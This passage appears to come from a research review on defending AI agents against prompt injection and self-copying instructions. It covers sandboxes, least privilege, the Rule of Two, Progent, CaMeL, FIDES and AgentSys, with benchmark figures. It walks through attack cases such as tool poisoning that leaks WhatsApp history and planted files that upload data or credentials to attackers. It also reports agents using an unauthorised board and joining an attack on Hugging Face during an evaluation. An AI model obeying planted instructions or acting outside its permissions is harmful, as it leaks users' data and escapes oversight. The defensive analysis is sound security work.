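**Write-protected configuration.** In Papadopoulos and colleagues' chains, agents that had saved an instruction in the personality file, which software loads automatically, infected the next agent 55 per cent of the time. The rate was lower, at 17 per cent, for agents that had saved it elsewhere, mostly because they never mentioned it in the next session.

Zhang and colleagues tested a sandbox that discarded every file change at the end of a session. Attack success fell to zero because nothing reached the real configuration. Restricting the commands an agent could run also reduced attack success to zero, but only because the harmful action failed. Agents still saved the instruction in 75 per cent of trials and repeated it in 70 per cent.

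The sandbox result applies only to spread through saved instructions. In one of Zha and Wang's frameworks, an agent that could not write files still passed instructions on during the same session. Protecting only the personality and rules files would leave other routes open, such as the list of scheduled tasks that some agents regularly reload. Few owners seem to use a sandbox. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues analysed had it switched on, although people who publish their settings may not be typical.

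The document-sharing study tested a classifier that checked, before the assistant saved an instruction to memory, whether it seemed to come from someone other than the user. The classifier flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. The attack was not designed to evade the classifier, so an attacker who tried to evade it might do better.

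Review also has to allow for repairs. Lin and colleagues recommend keeping earlier versions of memory so that owners can restore them. They cite an experiment in which deleting harmful saved procedures recovered little of an agent's lost performance, because the agent had already derived new procedures from them. Deleting the derived procedures too recovered more of the performance, but not all of it.

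If an agent kept separate memory for each room, an instruction saved in a public channel would not reappear when it worked in a private one. None of the four studies tested this directly. The closest support is Lin and colleagues' requirement that an agent retrieve only memories the current user is entitled to use. Separate memory would not be enough by itself, since the assistants in the document-sharing study already had private memories and still infected each other through files. Separation can also hide useful warnings, as it did in *Agents of Chaos* when Ash met the impostor again in a private channel.

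**Limits on automatic posting.** Infected agents in Zha and Wang's tests spread instructions during scheduled sessions, without anyone prompting them. Turning off messaging stopped the spread but left the instruction in the agent's files, where it could take effect again if messaging was turned back on. A milder limit, such as requiring approval for posts that nobody requested, should reduce $k$, but the studies did not measure by how much.

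Zha and Wang also built a defence that blocks risky actions after an agent has read untrusted content, until something other than the model clears it. They proved that the defence breaks the sequence of writing, reloading and acting if the software catches every reload and correctly labels untrusted text. Risky actions include messaging other agents and saving memories, so an agent in a room full of strangers could soon lose much of its ability to cooperate. They reported that ordinary work continued in the one framework they tested, but gave no task-completion figures.

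There is little evidence on how much containment reduces cooperation between agents. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigne-Lefebvre and colleagues studied malicious instructions spreading among agents in a simulated chemical plant. In that study, defences that reduced the spread could also impair collaboration, according to Wu, Ying and colleagues in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

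### Spread outside the laboratory

All the infection rates above come from controlled tests or simulations. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had also found self-copying injections, involving email, files and Slack messages, but had seen no effects outside simulated tool calls (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). In one example, an assistant included an entire planted email in its reply, which passed the instruction on to whoever read the reply. OpenAI found the problem in June while using GPT-Red, its automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6 (CBINEWS, 2026, *AI版蠕虫攻击现身*). It has since made self-copying one of the attacks it uses to train future models.

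On Moltbook, a working network, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours, a figure cited in *Share-Borne AI Virus*. The figure does not measure how many agents obeyed the injections. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined activity on the site and found several attempts at self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

Agents have influenced each other on a large scale without planted text. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board during an evaluation, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents that rarely start unsafe work may still readily continue it. Across 20 test scenarios, agents caused harm in at most 5 per cent of normal tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when they took over work that was already unsafe. Wu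 and colleagues wrote the unsafe work into the agents' history and did not show it spreading from agent to agent. None of these studies or reports confirms that a planted, self-copying instruction has spread among agents in everyday use.

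## Limiting each agent's tools and permissions

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a sandbox stopped self-copying instructions by preventing agents from making lasting changes to their own configuration, an ability they did not need. This applies least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the tools, data and permissions its present task requires. The website AI Engineer traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder, who in 1975 advised designers to check every access to a protected resource, refuse any access that has not been permitted, and grant only necessary authority. In the agent loop, least privilege shrinks the permissions $P$, which limits the effects of planted text even when the model follows it.

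### Five lines along which to limit an agent

An administrator can set limits on:

- which tools the agent has
- which arguments (inputs) each tool accepts, such as the addresses an email tool can write to
- whose credentials the tools use
- how long each permission lasts
- which room or task the permission covers.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, focuses on the last three. It advises companies to give agents short-lived credentials that work for one task and one service, rather than long-lived or shared passwords and keys. A short-lived credential can still be misused while it is valid, but its expiry limits what a thief can do with it later.

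The guide also gives an example of why the agent's task matters. An agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it to keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, in which case limits on tools and arguments alone would let the payment through, even though renewing means signing a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

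There are three ways to limit a tool. Removing it prevents every call to it. Narrowing it means rebuilding it so that it cannot make the unwanted request, for example by giving an email tool no recipient field and having it always write to the same person. A tool-call gate leaves the tool unchanged and checks each request before software executes it. A gate is more flexible because it can take into account earlier events in the session or ask a person, but it is also easier to get wrong because someone has to foresee the bad requests or list the good ones.

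### An agent in a room of ten people

Suppose ten employees of a small museum plan an exhibition in a chat room that includes an agent. The agent can read the museum's shared drive, search the web and open pages, and send email from the museum's address. The drive contains loan agreements, budgets, and a salary folder that only two of the ten may open. Staff also save documents from lenders and shipping firms there, so text written by outsiders can reach the agent through the drive as well as the web.

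With all its tools, the agent could read a planted instruction on a shipping firm's page and email the salary folder to a stranger. The table shows the effect of each restriction by itself.

| Restriction | Harm it stops | Harm that remains | Work the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove email | Messages in the museum's name | A request for a web page can carry private text in its address | All correspondence with lenders and shippers |
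| Limit email to the ten members | Mail to outsiders | Page requests still leak; colleagues may receive false messages or files they may not open | All correspondence with lenders and shippers |
| Remove web access | Text planted on web pages; leaks through page requests | Text planted in a saved document can trigger an email | Checking prices, routes and news |
| Allow searches but not opening pages | Leaks through requests to an attacker's page | Text planted in search results or documents can trigger an email | Reading pages in full |
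| Limit the drive to the exhibition folder | Exposure of salaries | Loan agreements and budgets can still leak | Questions about past exhibitions |
| Hold mail to outsiders for review | Unreviewed mail to outsiders | Reviewers make mistakes; page requests still leak | Prompt replies when no reviewer is available |

If the museum removed only email, the agent could still send data out through the web. It would be better to restrict the agent to the exhibition folder, let it search the web but not open pages, and let it write only to the ten members and to lenders and shippers on a fixed contact list. Even if the agent followed a planted instruction, it could then neither read the salaries nor write to a stranger. An employee would have to send the first message to any new shipper, but that is a small inconvenience.

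These restrictions would not prevent all harm. The agent could still send one lender's agreement to another lender, or give a shipper the wrong collection date, because both calls use a permitted tool and a permitted address. It could also recommend a poor shipper because of text planted in the firm's brochure.

### Whose authority a room agent should use

In a private conversation, an assistant can reasonably borrow the permissions of the person it is helping. In the museum's room there are ten people with different permissions. Let $P_i$ be what member $i$ may do, $P_r$ what the person making the request may do, and $P_a$ what an account belonging to the agent may do. The agent could act under any of these:

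$$P_r \;\text{(the requester's)}, \qquad \bigcap_{i=1}^{10} P_i \;\text{(the room's)}, \qquad P_a \;\text{(its own)}.$$

If an agent acts with the requester's permissions, users can't get it to do anything they couldn't do themselves. But if only two of the ten people in a chat room have access to salaries and one of them asks about staff costs, the other eight also see the answer. The agent may also follow instructions planted in a message or document, using the permissions of whoever is asking. In *OMNI-LEAK*, the attacker only had to wait for a privileged user to ask an ordinary question.

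The agent can do only what all ten members of the room are allowed to do, so its answers can't reveal a file that one of them isn't allowed to open. But adding one contractor with few permissions reduces what the agent can do for everybody. Software would also have to check each member's permissions in every connected system.

A separate account for the agent is simpler to run and leaves a clear record. It also works for scheduled tasks, which may have no requester present. However, every member can then use $P_a$, including any permissions in it that they lack themselves.

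#### Claude Tag

In channels, Claude Tag, the Slack assistant Anthropic launched in June 2026, uses its own accounts and credentials, which an administrator sets up, instead of borrowing a user's permissions. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why borrowing them fails. Agents now keep working after the person who asked has logged off, and when several people steer one agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones.

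Administrators group credentials into "access bundles" and attach them to a channel, a workspace or the whole organisation. Each private channel has a separate identity, while public channels in a workspace share one. The agent can therefore do more with the same request in an engineering channel than in a general one. Within a channel, however, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* says that what the agent can do "never changes based on who asked". Someone who cannot open a code repository can have Claude read it if the channel's bundle includes access to it. Anthropic acknowledges that this is unusual.

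One-to-one direct messages normally use the person's own Claude account and connections instead. Anthropic recommends them for email drafts and other personal work.

The security company Tenable examined the design and discussed it with Anthropic. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) notes that managing a Slack channel is now part of managing access to other systems. In most Slack workspaces anyone can join a public channel, so attaching a bundle to a public channel gives the bundle's access to anyone who joins. Anthropic warns of this in its documentation and tells administrators to keep powerful credentials in private channels.

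Tenable also reports that, for services such as Google Drive, the bundle reuses the login of the administrator who set up the connection. If that administrator used an everyday work account, the channel could reach any document that account can open. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that no personal credentials are involved and that a shared channel therefore cannot give access to someone's private documents. Keeping those documents out of reach depends on the administrator creating a dedicated account first.

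Anthropic has since documented many ways to narrow access. By early December 2026, companies on its Enterprise plan could restrict the assistant to people with certain roles. When someone without such a role replies in a thread, the model still receives the reply, labeled as coming from a person who can't use the assistant. Anthropic says Claude reads the reply only as context, but this is a weaker protection than keeping the message out because it depends on the model following the label.

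By default, Claude doesn't answer in channels that include a guest from outside the workspace. Administrators can allow it to answer there, but only with the access attached directly to that channel. Guests can then use that access and have Claude change the channel's saved notes, but they can't approve a permission request.

Another default lets Claude Tag's workspace search cover every public channel, including those the agent hasn't joined, so text that one employee posts in an obscure channel may reach the agent while it works for others. The conditions for the Slack AI attack of 2024 were similar. Administrators can limit the search to channels the agent is in, though Anthropic says most organisations can leave the default alone.

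Anthropic's advice on how much access to give agents is not entirely consistent. It says the teams that benefit most grant "generous access from the start" and reduce it later, but it also recommends beginning with a few channels and adding one deliberate grant at a time. Only the second approach follows least privilege, and it resembles Tenable's advice to give each channel the minimum it needs. Shared credentials conflict with OpenAI's guidance, although Anthropic lets the agent exchange a signed token for a short-lived credential for some cloud services.

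Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, credits the design with giving every action a clear owner whose access a company can revoke, but argues that it moves the hardest part of the problem elsewhere. Knowing which account acted does not show whether the person asking was entitled to the result. In June, Anthropic said it planned an optional check that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allow it ($P_a \cap P_r$ in the notation above).

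That check would stop members from using the agent to get access they lack, but the whole room would still see the answer. The museum could sensibly give the agent its own account, with access to only what all ten members may see. For anything more sensitive, the agent could apply the combined check and reply privately. Neither measure would help the agent distinguish a member's instruction from one on a web page.

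### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. Willison described one such combination in June 2025, the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. It makes an agent vulnerable to data theft, and he advises users to avoid it altogether. This is hard because people connect tools from different suppliers without considering their combined permissions, and a single tool can supply all three parts. GitHub's official connector for agents, for example, could read private code and public issue reports, which anyone can write, and could publish changes where outsiders would see them. Outside communication is also hard to rule out, because even a link can provide it, as in the Slack AI attack.

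Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. In Meta's example, an email assistant could read mail only from trusted senders (keeping B and C), work in a test environment without real data (A and C), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B). The museum's agent has all three properties, and the measure in each row of the earlier table weakens one of them.

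Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because his trifecta covered only data theft, while the rule's "changing state" also covers harms such as deleting files. He then updated the post to object that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the power to change things as safe, even though that pair can cause harm without any private data. If the museum's agent lost access to the drive but kept the web and email, a planted instruction could still make it send fraudulent invoices from the museum's address.

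Meta could reply that the museum's email account is a sensitive system, so the agent also has property B. But if every system that can do harm counts as sensitive, B and C largely overlap, and the rule would ban agents from combining untrusted input with any consequential action. That would be safer, but it would also rule out many of the agents Meta hopes to permit.

The rule has two further weaknesses in the systems described here. It applies to one session at a time, but an instruction saved to memory while the agent reads the web can take effect in a later session, when the agent has access to private data and email. It also applies to each agent separately, and agents that each follow it can still cause damage together. In *OMNI-LEAK*, neither sub-agent broke the rule, but together they had all three properties. A designer would have to count the properties of the whole system, including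 anything it keeps in memory.

Meta says the rule does not replace least privilege or cover lesser harms, such as misinformation in an answer. It also says a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta expects the rule to be hard to apply to agents that run in the background, where asking a person is disruptive.

### Progent

Under both rules, an agent's abilities are fixed for a session. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead checks every tool call against a policy written for the task. A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. It can also specify what happens after a refusal, such as stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else.

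For each proposed call $c$, the software checks the "forbid" rules for that tool before the "allow" rules, and blocks anything that no rule covers:

$$c \text{ runs} \iff \text{no forbid rule matches } c \;\text{ and }\; \text{at least one allow rule matches } c.$$

If a museum employee asks the agent to summarise the shipping contract and email the summary to Priya, a suitable policy would allow the agent to open that contract and send email to Priya's address. If a planted instruction told the agent to send the contract to any other address, the software would block the call because no rule allows it, without having to recognise the attack.

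#### How the policy changes during a task

Nobody could write such policies by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It produces the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. This policy often leaves out permissions the task needs. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The agent has to open the email to learn that it must read other messages and post a summary to Slack. One of those messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The real task and the attack both require permissions missing from the first policy, and the agent learns of both from tool results.

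Progent handles updates in three steps.

1. The model decides whether the latest tool call could justify a change, without seeing the call's result.
2. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy, $P'$.
3. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the calls that the old and new policies allow.

Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. If the solver finds that $A(P') \subseteq A(P)$, the new policy $P'$ adds no permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a setting chosen beforehand. A model misled by planted text therefore cannot add permissions without approval. But the solver can't distinguish expansions for Alice's tasks from expansions for the attacker's, so that person or setting must decide whether to allow them.

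#### Security and utility

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two collections of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks. GPT-4o wrote the policies. The attack success rates below are percentages.

| Test and agent model | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, first policy never changed | 39.9 | 2.5 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, every expansion approved | 39.9 | 1.0 |
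| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3 | 3.9 |

The agents' success at ordinary tasks stayed about the same on both benchmarks, with at most a marginal drop for some models on AgentDojo. Only 6 per cent of policy updates were expansions, so a person reviewing expansions would have few to check. On a system with a coordinator and six specialist sub-agents, one policy covering all of them stopped more than 95 per cent of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

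A comparison of Progent with a simpler defence supports restricting the arguments that tools accept over removing tools. The simpler defence had a model choose the tools a task needed and removed the rest. Agents using it completed fewer ordinary tasks than agents using Progent. It also let more attacks through, because the remaining tools accepted any arguments.

The main result of 1.0 per cent came from a setting that approved every expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user, which makes the test demanding in one respect. However, the solver blocked nothing, so the figure measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies while reading planted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and that people make mistakes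 when they write policies by hand. The solver check answers the first objection, as it applies to policy updates, only when expansions are not approved automatically.

The attacks that succeeded on ASB mostly used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that people could have told the two apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. Progent also does not address attacks that stay within a task's proper permissions, such as steering an agent towards one seller's product, or attacks that affect only what the agent writes.

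Progent's most serious limit in a shared room is its assumption that the user's request is honest. In the *LivePI* room attacks, OpenClaw passed a stranger's message to the model as a user request. Progent would have based its policy on that message and could have allowed the transfer the stranger wanted. An administrator can prevent this with fixed rules that override each task's policy, such as a ban on all payments, but then the owner can't use the agent to pay anyone either.

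### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

Rules about tool names and arguments are less useful for a tool that runs code, because a single permitted call can contain a whole program. A sandbox restricts what that program can access. Anthropic distinguishes a sandbox from a permission gate in its deployment guide for the programming agent Claude Code, and recommends file-system controls to limit what the agent can write.

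Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files but write only inside its working folder, and it blocks network connections by default. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, these restrictions made it possible to ask users for permission 84 per cent less often.

Limits on tools and permissions matter even when the model is hard to fool, as an internal Anthropic exercise showed in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. One of the prompt's otherwise routine steps was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a filter that checks for conflicts with the user's wishes would not have caught it. Anthropic concluded that only blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach would have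 helped.

An agent restricted to approved addresses can still send data to an attacker. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to function. Outside researchers planted a file containing instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The sandbox worked correctly in allowing the upload, because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic now has software inside the sandbox that rejects requests carrying any key except the session's own. It advises designers to treat an approved address as permission to use everything that address offers. The museum would face the same problem if it approved its file-storage provider's web address, because an attacker could also open an account there.

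Claude Tag gives each Slack thread its own sandbox and keeps credentials outside it. A proxy, also outside the sandbox, checks every outgoing request against the administrator's rules, attaches a credential if one applies, and blocks destinations that nobody has allowed. By default, a new installation can reach a documented set of sites for software developers. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers and aren't covered by the proxy's rules, so untrusted text can still come in even when the proxy blocks every destination.

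Pluto Security, a security company, confirmed that the proxy blocked unapproved destinations. It also reported that Claude refused every injection the company tried through Slack messages, code repositories and other routes. The blocking is the stronger finding because it should work however an injection is worded, while the refusals cover only the injections Pluto Security tried.

### Tools that change after approval

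An agent chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, which are part of its context. Whoever writes a description can therefore use it to give the model instructions. Kim and colleagues list this as a separate route of attack, called tool poisoning. Checking a description before approving the tool helps only if the description stays the same, and under the Model Context Protocol, the tool's supplier can change it later.

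The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem in April 2025 with an agent connected to tools from two suppliers. One supplier's tools were genuine and gave the agent access to the user's WhatsApp account. The attacker supplied the other tool, which offered something harmless when the user approved it. The attacker's server later replaced that tool's description with one containing instructions, and the agent used the genuine WhatsApp tool to send the user's message history to the attacker. The attack worked even though the attacker's tool never had access to WhatsApp, because the agent had that access and read both suppliers' text in the same context.

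Software can compare each tool's description with the approved version and disable the tool if they differ. This check would have caught the WhatsApp attack, but it would miss a tool whose behavior changes while its description stays the same. Anthropic notes that users can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep it at the version they inspected, whereas a tool on someone else's server can change at any time. Anthropic continuously reviews the tools in its directory and recommends trying any others on fake data first. Such a trial would not have exposed Invariant Labs' tool, which was harmless until after approval.

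### Who is responsible for which limits

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published in June 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, divides responsibility for these controls among different parties as follows.

| Group | Responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how others will use their models; defend against prompt injection, poisoned memory and misuse of tools |
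| Deployers, who offer agents to users | Sandboxes, least privilege, checks on inputs and outputs, monitoring and, where appropriate, logs |
| Suppliers of tools and of the software that runs agents | None listed |
| Third parties, such as shops and websites | May be able to detect what an agent has authority to do |
| Users | Decide what to use agents for; grant and revoke permissions |

The forum recommends that deployers enforce fixed limits on tools and actions from outside the model, where planted text can't override them, rather than rely on detecting attacks. It describes tool suppliers but gives them no duties in this list, although only a supplier can promise not to change a tool after approval. As a remedy, it suggests that developers offer directories of vetted tools.

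The division is also a poor fit for shared rooms. The forum expects users to grant and revoke permissions, but in a Claude Tag channel an administrator does this, and most people who instruct the agent can't change its permissions.

The forum lists as an open question whether agents could receive each permission only when a task requires it and lose it immediately afterwards. This would suit the museum's occasional letter to a new shipper. It would be much less suitable for recurring work such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, because someone would have to renew the permission each time or leave it in place.

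## Tracking where data came from before a tool may use it

Even with every restriction suggested for it, the museum's agent could still send one lender's agreement to another lender. A check of the proposed call alone cannot establish whose document the message contains, or whether an employee or a shipping firm's brochure prompted the agent to send it. Information-flow control supplies this history. Software labels each piece of data as it enters the system, keeps the labels attached when it copies or combines data, and checks them before a tool runs. Denning published the method's mathematical form in 1976, long before language models.

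### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply the method to the agent loop. Every item carries two labels. The trust label is $T$ (trusted) or $U$ (untrusted), depending on whether an outsider could have written the item. The secrecy label can be as simple as "public" or "secret", but in an office it is more useful to list the people who may read the item, $R$. When software combines two items, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind:

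$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (t_1 \sqcup t_2,\; R_1 \cap R_2), \qquad T \sqcup T = T, \quad T \sqcup U = U \sqcup U = U.$$

One untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted, and only people who may read every ingredient may read the result.

Language models make this rule expensive. Nobody can reliably say which parts of a model's context influenced its output, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as still open. For now, software has to assume that everything did, so a proposed tool call takes the combined label of the whole context:

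$$\ell(a_t) = \bigsqcup_{x \in C_t} \ell(x).$$

Software then runs a tool with serious consequences only if the call is trusted, and runs a tool that sends information only if every recipient is in $R$.

Suppose a museum employee asks the agent to compare a shipping firm's latest quote with the exhibition budget and email the result to Priya, who is on the ten-person planning team. The firm sent the quote to the whole team.

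| Item | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | $T$ | Anyone |
| Budget | $T$ | The ten members |
| Firm's email | $U$ | The ten members and the firm |
| Context after the agent has read all three | $U$ | The ten members |

If the firm's email contained an instruction to send the budget back to the firm, both rules would block the call. But the trust rule would also block the message to Priya, even if the firm's email were innocent, because the labels would be the same. The museum could drop the trust rule for mail between colleagues, but planted text could then make the agent send colleagues false messages. Alternatively, the museum could keep the untrusted email away from the model that chooses the tools.

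### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which takes this approach. It builds on the "dual LLM pattern" that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model has the tools and another reads the untrusted text. CaMeL would handle the museum's request in three steps.

1. A planning model receives the employee's request but none of the documents. It writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the firm's latest email, opens the budget, has the two compared and sends the result to Priya.
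2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the documents and produces the comparison. The planning model does not see their text.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It records where each value came from, and before each tool call it checks whether the policy allows those values to go there.

Planted text in the firm's email reaches only the second model. It can distort the comparison, but it cannot add a tool call or change the recipient, because the program, which names Priya as the recipient, was written before any model read the email. The interpreter's checks matter when a plan takes an address from a document. If the employee had asked the agent to reply to whatever address the quote gave, the interpreter could still refuse to send the budget there.

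*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that choosing Python makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, because a value's type can change while the program runs and an error can send the program down a different path.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system keeps the ordinary agent loop. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can see some of the results. When a result would make the context more restricted, software stores it under a variable name and shows the planner only that name. The software can also hide single fields, so the planner may see an email's date but not its body.

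In the museum example, the planner would ask an isolated model to compare the hidden email with the budget, receive the answer as another variable, and pass that variable to the email tool. The policy can require that a trusted source choose the tool and recipient but allow an untrusted message body, so the message to Priya goes through.

The planner sometimes needs to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label. It can also have the isolated model answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. FIDES adds the form of the answer to the label, ranked by how much information it can hold:

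$$\text{yes/no} \sqsubseteq \text{choice from a list} \sqsubseteq \text{free text}.$$

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner receives only a yes or no answer on whether there is a request. The isolated model then extracts the details into a variable, whose contents go to the calendar tool without reaching the planner. A yes or no cannot contain an instruction, so a policy may accept it. But the sender still controls that answer, and can put a false meeting in the calendar by proposing one.

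FIDES also does not stop people from inferring secrets from the agent's actions. If the agent writes to a lender only when the budget exceeds a certain sum, the lender learns something about the budget from receiving any message. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would essentially mean banning all outside communication once the agent had read anything secret.

#### The first AgentDojo results

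Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks switched on, none succeeded against either. (The benchmark's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them.)

The zero result depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels fitted the attacks in advance. A company would have to decide what to distrust without knowing where an attack would come from. The researchers also did not count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything.

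The label checks alone stopped the attacks, so the added value of FIDES depends on how many more tasks it lets an agent complete. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
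| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50 per cent of tasks, compared with 42 per cent for the basic agent with checks and 84 per cent for the agent with no protection. It therefore recovered only a fifth of the performance lost to the checks. Part of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

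Microsoft, where Costa and colleagues work, added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026 as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the feature treats the output of any unlabeled tool as trusted and public. A developer who forgets to label a tool that reads incoming mail therefore loses the protection without warning. Microsoft is asking users whether it should reverse this default.

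### Later tests of CaMeL and FIDES

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (*AgentSys*, 2026) and Li, Wang and colleagues (*PACE*, 2026) each reran CaMeL on AgentDojo while testing their own defences. All figures are percentages.

| Rerun and model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7 | 0 | 63.5 | 30.0 |
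| Li and colleagues, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0 | 0.3 | 62.6 | 35.1 |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8 | 28.1 | 75.7 | 60.0 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 36.1 | 73.8 | 57.0 |

Both groups found that CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, although the difference was smaller on the two models where CaMeL also stopped fewer attacks. In Wen and colleagues' test, CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens, compared with 0.82 million for the unprotected agent.

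The two groups disagree about security. A success rate of 36 per cent is hard to reconcile with a design in which planted text cannot add a tool call. Li and colleagues report the most successful group of attacks for each model, which raises their figures. They also focus on attacks that reach the planner itself, for instance through tool descriptions, and a planner that reads a poisoned description no longer works from trusted text alone. The way they adapted CaMeL to their test may also have affected the result.

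In the same rerun, attacks on WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks, succeeded more often with FIDES than with no defence on all three models. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate rose from 4.8 to 23.8 per cent. Label checks can only block calls, so they should not help an attacker. The increase suggests a problem with the adaptation of FIDES, which makes the rerun poor evidence against the method. In both studies, the researchers were also comparing CaMeL or FIDES with a system of their own.

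### AgentSys and isolated memory

AgentSys separates planning from reading without using labels. Wen and colleagues began by observing that planted text stays in an agent's context, where the model rereads it at every later step. In AgentDojo tasks that took four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5 per cent of the time when the planted text arrived with the first call, 15.4 per cent with the second and 5.9 per cent with the third.

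In AgentSys, each tool call by the main agent starts a temporary worker agent. The main agent declares which fields it wants, such as a name and an email address, before any result arrives. The worker reads the raw result, returns those fields, and is then discarded along with the rest of the text. A worker can call more tools. If one of those calls would change something, a checking model first compares it with the user's request and the list of earlier calls, without seeing any raw results. If the checking model rejects the call, another model removes text that looks like an instruction and the worker tries again.

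With GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 30.7 to 0.8 per cent and completed 64.4 per cent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent. Most of the protection came from isolation. Removing the checking and cleaning models raised attack success only to 2.2 per cent, although task completion fell to 56.1 per cent. Removing isolation but keeping those two models raised attack success to 8.6 per cent.

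Untrusted text can pass from the worker to the main agent. Software checks only that the worker has returned data in a valid format, not that the data contains just the requested fields, and a text field such as a name can hold a sentence. Once such a sentence reaches the main agent, no label marks it as untrusted, and the checking model does not review the main agent's own calls. Attacks aimed at this gap achieved little in Wen and colleagues' tests, but the design has no other defense if one succeeds.

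### When nearly everything becomes untrusted

Labels become more restrictive as data moves through a system, and the combining rule never relaxes them. Researchers call this label creep, and it explains why the basic agent's success rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93 to 20 per cent. A single unnecessary step can make the context untrusted, as happened in one of those tasks when the agent requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one.

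Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated agent systems of different sizes and layouts to see how much a better design could help. The layout was closely related to how much useful work the labels blocked, with rank correlations as high as 0.96. How tools were divided among agents also had a substantial effect, but no design fully prevented the loss. A person or some part of the system also has to remove labels.

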